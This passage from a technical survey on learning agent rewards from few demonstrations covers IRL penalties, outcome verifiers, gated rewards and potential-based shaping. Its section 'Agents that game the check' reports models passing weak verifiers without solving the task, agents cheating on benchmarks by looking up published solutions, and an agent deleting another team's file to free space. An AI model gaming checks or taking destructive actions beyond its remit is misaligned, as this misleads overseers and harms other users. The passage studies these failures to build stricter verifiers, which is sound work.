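In the earlier ensemble example, the average scores were 1.0 for the expert route, 1.6 for the useless loop and 1.3 for the valid shortcut. If the reference policy takes the expert route 98% of the time and each of the others 1%, and we treat the whole route as one choice, the best policies are as follows.

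| β | Expert route | Useless loop | Valid shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 2% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 16% | 4% |
| 0.1 | 19% | 77% | 4% |

A strong penalty keeps the faulty reward from causing much damage. But no value of β makes the shortcut more likely than the loop, because both start with a probability of 1% and the loop has the higher score.

The choice of reference matters as much as β. InversePRM penalises distance from the previous round's policy, so the reference changes each round. If the reward stays the same and each round optimises fully, ten rounds with β = 1 end at the policy in the last row, with the loop at 77%. A changing reference therefore slows the learner down without limiting how far it goes. With a fixed reward this only delays the failure, but if the reward is refitted between rounds, new data may expose the loop before the learner has committed to it.

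### Similar actions, different states

A penalty on action probabilities doesn't directly control which states the learner visits. Wu and colleagues cite the standard worst-case result that if two policies differ by ε in their actions, their state distributions can differ by as much as ε/(1−γ) in total variation distance, where γ is the discount factor. With ε = 0.02, this bound is 0.4 when γ is 0.95 and 2 when γ is 0.99. A bound of 2 doesn't limit the difference at all, because total variation distance can't exceed 1.

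Departures from the reference compound, as they do for clones. If the learner departs on 2% of its steps, 55% of 40-step rollouts contain at least one departure, and any departure it can't undo affects every later state.

For a language model, the KL divergence also adds up over tokens. At 100 tokens per turn, a divergence of 0.001 per token comes to 0.1 per turn and 4 over a 40-turn task. The standard bound on total variation, √(KL/2), is then about 1.4, which is again uninformative because total variation can't exceed 1. A penalty that looks strict in a training log may therefore still let the learner move far from the states the experts reached on long tasks.

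### Changing the reward as slowly as the policy

A trust region is a hard limit on how far the policy may move in one update. Diwan, Tateo and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (TRIRL), add a correction to the reward so that the reward never gets ahead of the policy. The trust region surrounds the previous policy, which may be far from the expert's at first because training can start from random behaviour.

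Each round has three steps. If r is the current reward and x is the new discriminator's logit, multiplied by a constant, the method first proposes the reward

$$\tilde r=(1-\epsilon)\,r+\epsilon x.$$

The method then finds the best policy for the proposed reward within the trust region. This calculation also gives a number η ≥ 0, which is larger when the trust region restricts the policy more. The method then reduces the step size from ε to ε/(1+η) and recomputes the reward.

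Suppose an unfamiliar page has a reward of 0 and the new discriminator gives it a logit of 3. With ε = 0.5, the proposed reward is 1.5. If η = 4, the policy moves only a fifth of the way, so the step shrinks to 0.1 and the page's reward becomes 0.3. Diwan and colleagues prove that the policy found within the trust region is the best one for this corrected reward (with the usual bonus for varied behaviour).

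The final reward is a running average of the scores from many discriminators. In ordinary adversarial training, a page's score can rise again once the learner stops visiting it, and averaging should help with this. With a step size of 0.1, an old score keeps about 35% of its weight after ten more rounds.

TRIRL matched or beat the other methods in most cases when tested on simulated robots, with 30 demonstrations for most tasks. Diwan and colleagues put its overall advantage at a factor of 2.4. GAIL did poorly even with the same trust region, so limiting the size of policy updates doesn't by itself explain the gain.

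They also froze each learned reward and trained a new agent on it from scratch. On this scale, the expert scores 1.

| Robot | TRIRL, original agent | TRIRL, new agent | AIRL, original agent | AIRL, new agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| Half-Cheetah | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| Hopper | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.12 |

AIRL trained a better original agent than TRIRL on the hopper, but its frozen reward was almost useless for training a new agent. TRIRL's frozen rewards became less effective but could still train new agents.

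A more accurate discriminator helps Diwan and colleagues' method if the accuracy comes from better estimates of how often the expert and the learner take each step. They say that greater accuracy always helps, but a discriminator that has memorised 21 recorded steps is also very accurate, and averaging many such discriminators would not remove the error they share. The method can also fail to converge if the trust region is too loose, and takes very long if the region is too tight.

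*Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method that is guaranteed to make the demonstrations steadily more likely under the learned model.

### Generated expert actions

FM-IRL, whose discriminator measures distances with a generative model, uses the same model to hold the learner near the expert. The model generates a state s_G and an action a_G that resemble the expert's data, and training penalises the learner by

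$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert a_\pi-a_G\rVert^2,$$

where a_π is what the learner would do in that state. On a task where a robot arm picks up a block, Wan and colleagues found that weights of 0.5, 1 and 2 all worked better than no penalty, and 2 worked best.

This teaches the learner what to do in expert-like states, but not in the states it reaches itself. *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor, FA-OPD, that moves the penalty to the learner's own states. For each of these states, the generative model proposes an expert-like action, and training pulls the learner towards it. This resembles DAgger, with a model in place of the expert.

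They argue for keeping both the reward and the penalty. A learner trained on the reward alone may drift to states where the reward is misleading, while the penalty alone gives it steady corrections but no score to improve through exploration. In their tests, a moderate weight on the penalty worked better than either extreme.

However, the generative model is trained on no more data than the discriminator. On an expired-session page, it might propose "Return item" because the employee usually clicks that, although the page has no such button. The penalty helps when the learner is slightly off the expert's path and the right action is still similar. Further away, the demonstrations support neither the reward nor the action the penalty favors. Applying the penalty to text would also require a measure of similarity other than squared distance.

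### Looking less far ahead

A distant error in the reward matters less to a learner that plans over a shorter horizon. A spurious bonus of 1 that is 20 steps away is worth 0.82 with a discount factor of 0.99, but 0.12 with a discount factor of 0.9.

Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study what happens when an algorithm learns the reward and the policy with a discount γ below the true discount γ₀. With probability at least 1 − δ, they bound the loss by

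$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac{|S||\Pi_\gamma|}{2\delta}}+\frac{\gamma_0-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_0)(1-\gamma)}R_{\max}.$$

N is the number of expert steps, R_max is the largest reward, |S| is the number of states, and Π_γ is the set of policies that are optimal for some reward at discount γ. The first term measures the error from limited data and grows with γ. The second measures the error from being short-sighted and disappears when γ = γ₀. An intermediate γ may therefore work best.

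The bound is too loose to be useful for choosing that value. With γ₀ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the second term alone is 90 times R_max, and the largest possible loss is 100 times R_max.

Part of the explanation also seems wrong. The paper argues that Π_γ contains a single policy at γ = 0 and grows with γ, so a longer horizon leaves more room to overfit. But any deterministic policy is optimal at every discount if the reward is 1 for the actions it takes and 0 for all others. By the paper's definition, Π_γ therefore contains every deterministic policy for every γ. The trade-off in the bound still holds, because the factor 1/(1−γ)² makes the first term grow with γ.

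The experiments are more convincing than the theory. In four kinds of small artificial worlds with a true discount of 0.99, both algorithms tested learned best with a discount below 0.99, whatever the amount of data. With the least data, the best discount was high, because planning ahead let the algorithm infer actions in nearby states it had not seen. The best discount fell sharply as data increased and later rose again, so less data did not always favor a shorter horizon.

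Three recordings may well be few enough for a long horizon to help. Choosing the discount by cross-validation worked well in these worlds, and the shop could do the same by learning from two returns and testing on the third, but with only one held-out return the result would be very noisy. The algorithms also knew where every action led, which no web agent does.

### The price of staying close

Keeping an agent near the expert's states also makes it hard for the agent to outperform the expert. Wan and colleagues trained a two-legged walking robot on demonstrations of varying quality.

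| Expert's score | Their method | Better of two clones |
|---|---|---|
| 265 | 99 | 247 |
| 1,966 | 2,093 | 1,342 |
| 2,662 | 2,618 | 1,710 |
| 4,654 | 4,061 | 1,815 |
| 5,357 | 4,287 | 2,091 |

The method beat both clones in every case but the first. It outperformed its expert only once, by 6%, which is well within the variation between training runs, though their text counts two such cases. In the FA-OPD paper, Wan and colleagues accept that a policy learned this way can hardly surpass its demonstrations. The scores it reports for FA-OPD are identical to those in the earlier paper for FM-IRL, so we can't tell from this test whether moving the penalty to the learner's own states made any difference.

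Staying close to the expert's states can even prevent the agent from doing as well as the expert. Wu and colleagues point out that when the learner can't represent the expert's policy, it may need a different path to the same goal. For example, the employee might recognise the right kettle from memory, while the agent has to open both orders and compare them. Pessimism or a strong penalty would discourage the extra clicks the agent needs.

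Du and colleagues measured the loss of variety under their curriculum. Early in the reverse stage on WebShop, eight short attempts ended in about four different states on average. Late in that stage they ended in 2.2, and in 46% of cases all eight ended in the same one. The forward stage raised the average to 6.7 before it settled at 4.9, and success rose with it. Du and colleagues rewarded any attempt that completed the task, so the agent could leave the reference trajectories and still be rewarded. With a discriminator trained on three returns, there is no guarantee that a successful attempt will be rewarded if it takes a route the employee never used.

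## What does adding an outcome verifier repair?

An outcome verifier checks the final result, so it can reward a successful attempt regardless of the route the learner took. For code, it is usually a set of unit tests, while for the shop it might be a database query that checks for the right return. The query doesn't depend on the three recordings, so it works equally well on attempts that pass through pages the employee never opened.

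The query gives 1 if the learner signs in again after the expired session in (a) and completes the return. It also gives 1 if the learner makes the return through the shortcut in (b), but 0 if the learner circles the refund pages in (c) until the step limit. A discriminator trained on three demonstrated returns could easily score all of these alike.

However, a single 0 or 1 doesn't show which step mattered. An attempt that picks the wrong kettle at step 4 gets 0, and so does one that does everything right until its last click. The learner has to infer which step mattered from many attempts, and sometimes it can't. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues point out in *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) that GRPO, which compares whole attempts at the same task, learns nothing from a group in which every attempt gets the same result. If the learner succeeds 5% of the time, a group of eight attempts has a 66%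 chance of containing no success. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, that chance rises to 99%.

A learned reward scores every step, even in failed attempts, so it could fill this gap. The difficulty is keeping its errors from overriding the verifier's result.

### Changing the discriminator's labels

One option is to use the outcome when labelling the discriminator's training data. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do this for questions that come with an expert's written reasoning and answer. Their method, R-AIRL, replaces the usual labels of 1 for the expert and 0 for the learner with these:

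| Text | Label |
|---|---|
| The expert's reasoning | 1 |
| The learner's reasoning, if it reaches the expert's answer | 1 |
| The learner's reasoning, if it reaches a different answer | 0 |
| The expert's reasoning with an error inserted | 0 |

For arithmetic, errors are inserted by flipping a plus or minus sign, changing a number, or swapping the final answer with an earlier number. For medical and science questions, a language model writes plausible reasoning that leads to a wrong answer.

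The inserted errors help prevent source shortcuts. In the earlier example, the employee gave a short reason in 95% of returns and the agent in 5%, so a short reason added 2.94 to the ideal logit. Suppose half of the positive examples are now the employee's and half are the agent's correct returns. If all the negatives are the agent's wrong returns, a short reason appears in 50% of positives and 5% of negatives, so taken alone it still adds ln(0.50/0.05) = 2.30. If half of the negatives are instead the employee's own recordings with the wrong item swapped in, a short reason appears in 50% of both positives and negatives and adds nothing.

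If the expert is right, comparing the learner's answer with the expert's is the same as marking it against an answer key. Fanconi and colleagues describe their method as learning without an external verifier because it makes only this comparison. (RARO, another method that learns rewards from demonstrations, doesn't use a verifier either.) Their method also needs an expert answer to every question the learner practises on, so the shop could use it on only three requests. A database query can check any request whose desired result someone can specify.

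### R-AIRL's results

Fanconi and colleagues tested the labels separately with a 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The second column of numbers gives the probability that the learned reward ranks a correct response above an incorrect one. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Discriminator's training data | Accuracy of the trained model | Correct ranked above incorrect |
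|---|---|---|
| All expert text 1, all learner text 0 | 31% | 62% |
| Learner text labelled by answer agreement | 56% | 77% |
| Answer agreement and flipped signs | 56% | 85% |

Answer agreement also raised the reward's correlation with correctness from 0.18 to 0.47. Adding all the inserted errors raised it to 0.54 and cut the correlation with formatting from 0.28 to 0.11. The outcome information therefore accounts for nearly all of the gain in accuracy, while the inserted errors mainly improve the ranking. However, the scores' average calibration error rose from 8 percentage points to about 30, so a response scored 0.9 doesn't have a 90% chance of being correct.

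The main experiments trained three larger models on each of three datasets. They compared a sparse reward, which scores only the end of a response, with an interval reward, which scores every fifteenth token, and a dense reward, which scores every token. With Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, accuracy was 85.8% with the sparse reward, 78.8% with the interval reward and 38.4% with the dense reward. Supervised fine-tuning on the same demonstrations gave 70.1%. With Qwen3-4B, however, the dense reward nearly matched the sparse one, at 89.6% against 90.4%.

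Fanconi and colleagues attribute the instability to token-level errors by the discriminator, which make the reward noisier. R-AIRL also averages the token scores of a response into one number and reinforces every token equally, so training never used the main advantage of dense scores, which is that they can credit individual steps. The sparse reward is computed from the whole response, including the answer, which makes it much like a learned answer check.

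When Qwen2.5-7B was trained on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions from many subjects, the learned reward sometimes rose, or the discriminator's accuracy fell towards 50%, without any lasting gain in correct answers. This happened more often with denser rewards. Fanconi and colleagues conclude that neither change is good evidence of progress unless the share of correct answers also rises.

The best version of R-AIRL beat supervised fine-tuning in seven of the nine combinations of model and dataset, but only the three gains on GSM8K are clearly larger than the uncertainty in the figures. A plain outcome reward, which checks the answer directly, beat the best R-AIRL version in all nine, by 1.2 to 5.2 percentage points. If a reliable answer check is available, these results give no reason to train on R-AIRL's score instead.

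The score may still help locate mistakes. Fanconi and colleagues took correct maths solutions, inserted one error into each, and looked for the largest drop in the token scores. With Llama 3.1 8B, the drop was within one token of the error in 65.8% of cases, about 54 percentage points better than chance. However, the errors were changed operators and numbers, much like those in the discriminator's training data, so the score may be worse at locating other kinds of mistake.

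All of these are reasoning tasks, in which the model writes one continuous text and nothing responds to it. They don't test whether the reward can score a page that a website returns after an unusual click.

### Adding verified successes to the expert's side

The learner's own successes can also serve as demonstrations. *AIRL-S* (Jin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) keeps a store of responses that a verifier has marked correct and trains an AIRL discriminator to tell them from the learner's current responses. It adds new successes to the store during training and removes low-quality ones. In the experiments, the store held only the learner's own responses.

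The shop could start such a store with its three recordings. Once the learner has signed in again after an expired session and completed the return, the sign-in steps become positive examples, as does the shortcut once it has worked. This addresses a fault of ordinary retraining, which pushes the scores of good recoveries and better routes towards 0 because the expert never took them.

A short calculation shows what the discriminator learns in this setup. Suppose every positive example comes from the current learner's successful attempts at one task, and no history occurs twice in an attempt. Bayes' rule then gives the ideal logit for a step as

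$$\log\frac{P(s,a\mid\text{success})}{P(s,a)}=\log\frac{P(\text{success}\mid s,a)}{P(\text{success})}.$$

The discriminator turns the result at the end of an attempt into a score for each step. If the learner succeeds in 40% of attempts overall and in 60% of those that reach the return form, the step that opens the form scores ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. If only 4% of attempts succeed after the learner picks the wrong kettle, picking it scores ln(0.04/0.4) = −2.30.

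But this score measures how promising the learner's position is, not how much a step improved it. Suppose the learner goes from the form to the refund comparison pages and its chance of success stays at 60%. Each page it opens there earns 0.41, so ten pages earn 4.1. Adding up these scores can therefore reward the learner for opening pages without making progress, even when each score is accurate.

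Jin and colleagues train the learner on a weighted sum of two objectives:

$$J=\lambda J_{\text{AIRL}}+(1-\lambda)J_{\text{GRPO}}.$$

The first uses the discriminator's step scores, and the second uses the verifier's result. Training started from a 7-billion-parameter model and used about 160,000 questions, mostly maths with some coding. Here are the results for three values of λ.

| λ | MATH500 | AMC | MBPP (coding) |
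|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (verifier's result only) | 76.6 | 54.2 | 81.6 |
| 0.5 | 80.2 | 59.0 | 83.3 |
| 1 (step scores only) | 79.4 | 57.8 | 80.7 |

Using both worked best on all three tests, though the margins are small. AMC has 83 questions, so the gap between the first two rows is four questions. The last row also depends on the verifier, which determines what enters the store. The table gives some evidence that step scores add to an outcome check, but doesn't show that they can replace one. Like R-AIRL, AIRL-S has been tried on maths, science and coding questions rather than on agents.

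The method also needs some successes to learn from. If the learner never completes a return, the shop's collection stays at three recordings and the original problem remains.

### Adding the rewards together

The simplest combination adds the learned score to the verifier's result. In the table below, a return through the shortcut passes the check but has a learned score of −2 because its steps are unlike those in the employee's demonstrations. A return of the wrong kettle fails the check but has a learned score of 1.5 because it closely resembles the demonstrations.

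| Attempt | Verifier | Learned score | Sum | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right kettle, employee's route | 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Right kettle, shortcut | 1 | −2.0 | −1.0 | 0.9 |
| Wrong kettle, employee's style | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Circles the refund pages | 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.1 |

The sum scores the wrong kettle well above the shortcut, and the shortcut no higher than circling. Training on this sum would teach the learner to avoid the shortcut, even though it works.

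A small weight on the learned score can prevent this. With a weight of w, every pass outranks every failure if w times the largest gap between learned scores is below 1. The gap here is 3.5, so w has to be below about 0.29. But logits are unbounded, and their total over 40 steps can differ greatly between attempts. Limiting each score to a fixed range and averaging over the steps would bound the gap. Even then, a weight small enough to be safe may leave the learned score with little influence.

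Tao and colleagues report that simply blending a learned score with a verifier's result often makes training unstable. The AIRL-S objective is also a weighted sum, so in principle it could cause the same instability, although equal weights worked well in the AIRL-S tests.

### Letting the outcome decide

The gated reward in the last column comes from Tao and colleagues' method, HERO. It sorts a group of attempts into passes and failures and rescales the learned scores within each set, so that the lowest becomes u = 0 and the highest u = 1. The reward is then

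$$\hat r=\begin{cases}-\alpha+2\alpha u & \text{if the attempt fails}\\ 1-\beta+2\beta u & \text{if it passes.}\end{cases}$$

The table uses α = β = 0.1. Every pass outranks every failure as long as α + β is below 1. Tao and colleagues allow both to be as high as 1, which would let the two ranges overlap, but they found that α worked best between 0.05 and 0.2.

A 4-billion-parameter model was trained on 2,000 maths problems at a time. Its average accuracy over four tests with easily checked answers started at 48.2%.

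| Training problems | Verifier only | Learned score only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers easy to check | 58.3% | 56.4% | 62.0% |
| Answers hard to check | 47.4% | 55.1% | 56.8% |

On problems whose answers were hard to check, training on the verifier alone made the model slightly worse than it was before training. The experiment supports gating as a way to combine the verifier with a learned score, but that score came from an existing reward model for maths rather than from demonstrations. A discriminator trained on a few recordings might work much less well with the verifier.

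Ranking the failures helped more than ranking the passes. When only the failures had graded rewards, accuracy on easy-to-check tests rose from 59.4% to 61.4%, and on hard-to-check ones from 62.2% to 68.4%. Tao and colleagues explain that failures contain many different errors, so there is more to learn from comparing them.

When no attempt in a group passes the verifier, the learned score alone determines the update. For a learner that succeeds 5% of the time, this happens in about two thirds of groups of eight. GRPO usually divides the rewards in a group by their standard deviation, so learned scores that range from −0.1 to 0.1 can produce updates as large as scores that range from 0 to 1. Gating keeps passes above failures, but a weak learner can still over-optimise the learned score on tasks it always fails.

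*Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-supervised Non-verifiable Agentic Tasks* (2025) describes a related rule for agents. Step rewards can't be positive if the final answer is wrong, or negative if it is right. A convincing but failed attempt therefore gets no positive reward for its steps, but neither do six good steps if one bad click afterward makes the attempt fail.

### Shaping terms that cancel

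Potential-based shaping uses the learned score to guide individual steps while leaving the verifier in charge. It rewards changes in a potential Φ, here an estimate of how close the learner is to finishing. Over an attempt with T steps, everything cancels except the potentials at the two ends:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential is zero when the attempt ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and this is the same for every attempt from the same start.

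Suppose the shop's first page has a potential of 0.2, the order list 0.5, the return form 0.8 and the end 0. The refund comparison page wrongly has a potential of 0.95. Without discounting, the rewards are as follows.

| Attempt | Shaping terms | Verifier | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completes the return | 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Visits the comparison page, then completes it | 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.15 − 0.15 − 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
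| Gives up at the form | 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.8 | 0 | −0.2 |

The inflated potential adds 0.15 to the reward when the agent enters the comparison page and subtracts 0.15 when it leaves. The total reward for passing is still exactly 1 higher than for failing, however wrong the potentials are.

With discounting, the terms around a loop needn't add up to zero. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that they can even all be positive. The learner still can't gain by looping, because the total over the whole attempt is the same either way. A fixed bonus for every good-looking step lacks this protection. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeating such bonuses can favour longer attempts, as GAIL's positive rewards do.

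The cancellation requires every final state to have a potential of zero, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states. If the step limit stops the learner on the comparison page and the software leaves that page's potential at 0.95, the failed attempt earns 0.95 − 0.2 = 0.75, almost as much as a completed return.

*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) presents a form of shaping for language models that sets the potential of the question to zero and the potential of the finished response to its learned score. The shaping terms for a response then add up to that score, so the shaping has the same effect as adding the score to the reward and can change which response is best.

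If the potential at the end is zero, however, shaping has no effect on GRPO when GRPO compares whole attempts. Every attempt in the group gets the same extra −Φ(s₀), and subtracting the group's average removes it. Shaping can help only a method that gives different credit to different steps.

The guarantee also covers only the best policy. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily and lead exploration away from useful states. If the expired-session page has a very low potential, signing in again is still the right choice, but the learner may take a long time to discover that.

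A potential that came from a discriminator would change during training. According to *Length Value Model* (2026), the usual guarantee doesn't directly apply if the potential changes along with the policy, while *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping* cites a 2012 result that extends the guarantee to changing potentials. The two positions are compatible because the result depends on how the software scores pages. The terms still cancel if it scores each page once, on arrival, and later subtracts the same number, but not if it adds 0.8 when the learner reaches the form and subtracts 0.9 for it after an update.

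AIRL's function h is a natural candidate for the potential because it is meant to learn the value of each state, which a good potential should approximate. With three recordings, h may be badly wrong, but if it is used for shaping, its errors would only slow learning.

### Guidance from a reference policy

Choudhury tested a kind of shaping on ALFWorld, the text game about household chores. The aim was to train an agent with only 10,000 rollouts, given an existing reference policy μ that completed 65% of games. The reward model normally learns Q^π, the success the agent can expect after an action. Choudhury changed its training target to

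$$(1-\alpha)\,Q^{\pi}(s,a)+\alpha A^{\mu}(s,a),\qquad A^{\mu}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma V^{\mu}(s')-V^{\mu}(s).$$

Here V^μ(s) is the reference policy's expected success from state s, so its advantage A^μ measures whether an action raises or lowers that expected success. Without this term, the agent's success rate fell from 64% to 32% before recovering. With α = 0.5, it rose steadily to 82%, well above the reference policy's.

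The advantage has the form of a shaped reward with V^μ as the potential, but mixing it into Q loses shaping's guarantee that the order of actions is preserved. Suppose one action has Q^π = 0.8 and A^μ = −0.3, and another has Q^π = 0.6 and A^μ = 0.1. The agent would do better with the first, but averaging the two values gives targets of 0.25 and 0.35, so training favours the second. True shaping would subtract the same V^μ(s) from both Q-values and leave their order unchanged.

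The improvement also required more data than the 10,000 rollouts, because Choudhury estimated V^μ from 70,000 rollouts by the reference policy. The shop's three recordings couldn't provide such an estimate. All three succeeded, so they suggest a value of 1 for every page they contain, and they give no information about any other page.

### Checks that reject correct work

The verifier has been right every time so far, but in practice an automatic check can reject a correct result because it has an unexpected form. Tao and colleagues ran several checkers on 750 answers to maths problems that are hard to mark. One rule-based checker accepted only 10.1% of the correct answers and the best accepted 68.4%, while neither accepted more than 0.3% of the wrong ones. A learned reward model with a low threshold accepted 91.7% of the correct answers but also 46.4% of the wrong ones.

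Such errors do the most harm when they always affect the same kind of solution. Suppose the "Return an item" link records returns in a different database table from the one the verifier queries. Every return made through this shortcut gets a reward of 0, so the learner stops using the shortcut. The verifier then has the same bias as the discriminator against a route the employee never took.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes similar problems in systems that automatically rewrote the instructions for agents reviewing contracts. One check required an extracted passage to share at least half of its words with a human reviewer's selection, so it rejected correct extractions that left out standard wording. In another case, the system deleted correct rules to match a corrupted label.

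Even rare false passes can matter when real successes are rare. Suppose the learner succeeds in 5% of attempts, and the verifier accepts 70% of successes and 1% of failures. About 21% of the accepted attempts are failures. If AIRL-S stores accepted attempts as positive examples, the discriminator learns from those failures too.

### Agents that game the check

Training can also raise the number of false passes, because the learner gets the same reward for satisfying the check as for doing the task. If the shop's query only checks whether the right kettle was returned, an agent that returns everything in the order also passes.

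*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse et al., 2026) demonstrates this in a controlled experiment. Each puzzle describes toy trains, and the model must find a rule that explains which ones go east, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". A weak verifier checks only whether the answer gives the right direction for each train, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name instead of finding a rule. A stricter verifier renames the trains and checks the answer again, so a list of names fails while a real rule still passes.

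They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, one with each verifier. For the copy trained with the weak verifier, the rewards from both verifiers rose together until about step 250. After that, the weak verifier's reward kept rising while the stricter verifier's levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. For the copy trained with the stricter verifier, the gap stayed close to zero.

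Finished models also give answers that pass only the weak check. GPT-5-nano did so on 368 of 1,000 puzzles, and the larger GPT-5 did so on 4. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 never did, but a later version trained with more reinforcement learning did so on 13.

Agents have many more ways to cheat than a model that only writes an answer. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. The rate ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one run in which an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. A check that measured only the free space would have passed this run.

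*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found that more than a third of passes on security tasks involved cheating, such as searching the internet for published solutions. Telling the models not to cheat reduced cheating overall, but a few models cheated more. The UK's AI Security Institute has seen similar behaviour and reviews its published capability tests by hand.

Demonstrations could help catch cheating, since an agent that deletes tests or cancels other customers' orders probably behaves nothing like the expert. But the safer ways of combining the learned reward with the verifier limit this benefit. Under a gated reward, a cheat that passes the verifier still outranks every honest failure. Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, so if cheating is the best way to satisfy the verifier, it stays the best. Adding the learned score could push a cheat below an honest failure,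 but it could also push the valid shortcut below one, as in the earlier table.

A stricter verifier avoids this trade-off. The shop could compare the whole database before and after an attempt and fail any attempt that changed something besides the requested return. It could also plant test cases that no honest agent can pass, as Wahi does. For example, a request to return a kettle the customer never bought should never produce a valid return, so an agent that passes the check must have cheated.

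### What demonstrations still add

With a good verifier, demonstrations mostly reduce the amount of practice an agent needs. On ALFWorld, InversePRM, which learns from 10,000 demonstrations, led AgentPRM, which learns from outcomes, by 12 games after the first round but by only one after the second. AgentPRM reached 88.1% after a third round, compared with InversePRM's final 86.6%, so the demonstrations gave no clear advantage in the end.

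Demonstrations matter more when early successes are very rare. If a learner succeeds once in a thousand attempts, GRPO has almost nothing to compare. The learner may succeed often enough to learn if it first clones a few recordings or restarts from points near their end. Even three recordings could be enough for requests like the recorded ones.

Demonstrations also show preferences that the check leaves out. For example, the employee may always refund the card the customer used and leave a polite note, while the query only confirms that a return exists. A gated reward works well for these preferences because it uses the learned score to rank returns that pass the check.

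A learned score is also available before the agent acts, whereas the verifier needs a finished attempt. If an action can't be undone, such as issuing a refund, a warning beforehand is more useful than a failed check afterwards. Choudhury had the agent propose several actions at each turn and take the one that InversePRM's reward model scored highest. With up to 32 candidates, this raised the first-round agent's success rate from 82.8% to 88.0%. The starting agent, trained only by supervised fine-tuning, improved less, from 64.9% to 69.0%.

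Finally, the recordings can test the verifier. It should pass all three returns and fail copies with the wrong kettle swapped in. This test takes minutes and catches gross mistakes, but a verifier that rejects 30% of correct work would still pass all three recordings about a third of the time.

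## Can a reward be built to generalise from few demonstrations?

A pessimistic reward treats an unfamiliar page as bad until data show otherwise, and a verifier requires someone who can write it. Another approach is to choose a reward model that is likely to be right about unfamiliar pages from the start. The three recorded returns don't determine what those pages are worth, so the model has to rely on an assumption, and its accuracy on those pages depends on how good that assumption is.

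### Assuming that related tasks look alike

*Generalize and Guide* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) assumes that expert behaviour has a common structure across related tasks. Its method, MPG, uses a few demonstrations of the target task and 200 of each related task, but the learner practises only on the target. For the shop, the related tasks might be exchanges, cancellations and warranty claims.

MPG's reward has two parts. The first is a discriminator that takes a whole demonstration and a single step as input, and estimates whether an expert doing the demonstrated task would take that step.

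| Demonstration | Step | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A return | From an expert's return | 1 |
| A return | From an expert's exchange | 0 |
| A return | From the learner's practice | 0 |

Training uses the same kinds of pairs for the related tasks, so the discriminator has thousands of examples from which to learn which steps suit a given demonstration.

The second part, p(s), estimates how far a state is from the expert's states. Training pushes p up on the learner's states as far as two rules allow:

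$$p(s_{\text{expert}})=0,\qquad p(s_t)\le p(s_{t+1})+\zeta.$$

The second rule applies to every transition the learner has made, and ζ is 0.001. If the quickest way back that the learner has found takes three clicks, p can't exceed 0.003. If it has found no way back, p can rise to its cap of 1. The full reward is

$$R=d(s_t,a_t)+\lambda\,[\,p(s_t)-p(s_{t+1})\,],$$

where d is the discriminator's output and λ is 100. Each step towards the expert's states earns 0.1, and each step away costs 0.1. An ideal GAIL discriminator gives every help page the same score of 0, whereas this term shows the learner which click leads out. Its total around a loop is zero, like a shaping term's. However, d is never negative, so a long attempt can still collect more reward than a short one.

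MPG also counts a learner's state as an expert state when d exceeds a threshold of 0.8 or 0.9. This extends the region that p leads back to, but it spreads the discriminator's mistakes. If the discriminator wrongly gave the refund comparison page 0.95, the second part would start guiding the learner towards that page.

### MPG's results

Liu and Zhang tested MPG on a maze, a block-stacking task and seven tasks for a simulated robot arm. Starting positions varied, so a few demonstrations couldn't show every case. The table compares MPG's success rate on each task with that of the best of nine other methods for that task.

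| Task | Target demonstrations | MPG | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 2 | 94.1% | 96.0% |
| Open a door | 2 | 97.0% | 50.2% |
| Open a drawer | 5 | 94.1% | 66.4% |
| Unlock a door | 5 | 78.6% | 61.4% |
| Slide a plate back | 5 | 63.9% | 35.5% |
| Lock a door | 10 | 57.6% | 52.0% |
| Press a button behind a wall | 10 | 90.5% | 69.0% |
| Stack blocks | 25 | 61.6% | 25.9% |
| Pull a lever | 25 | 93.2% | 52.2% |

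MPG averaged 81.2%. GAIL averaged 35.9%, although it also had the related demonstrations, which it used as extra negative examples.

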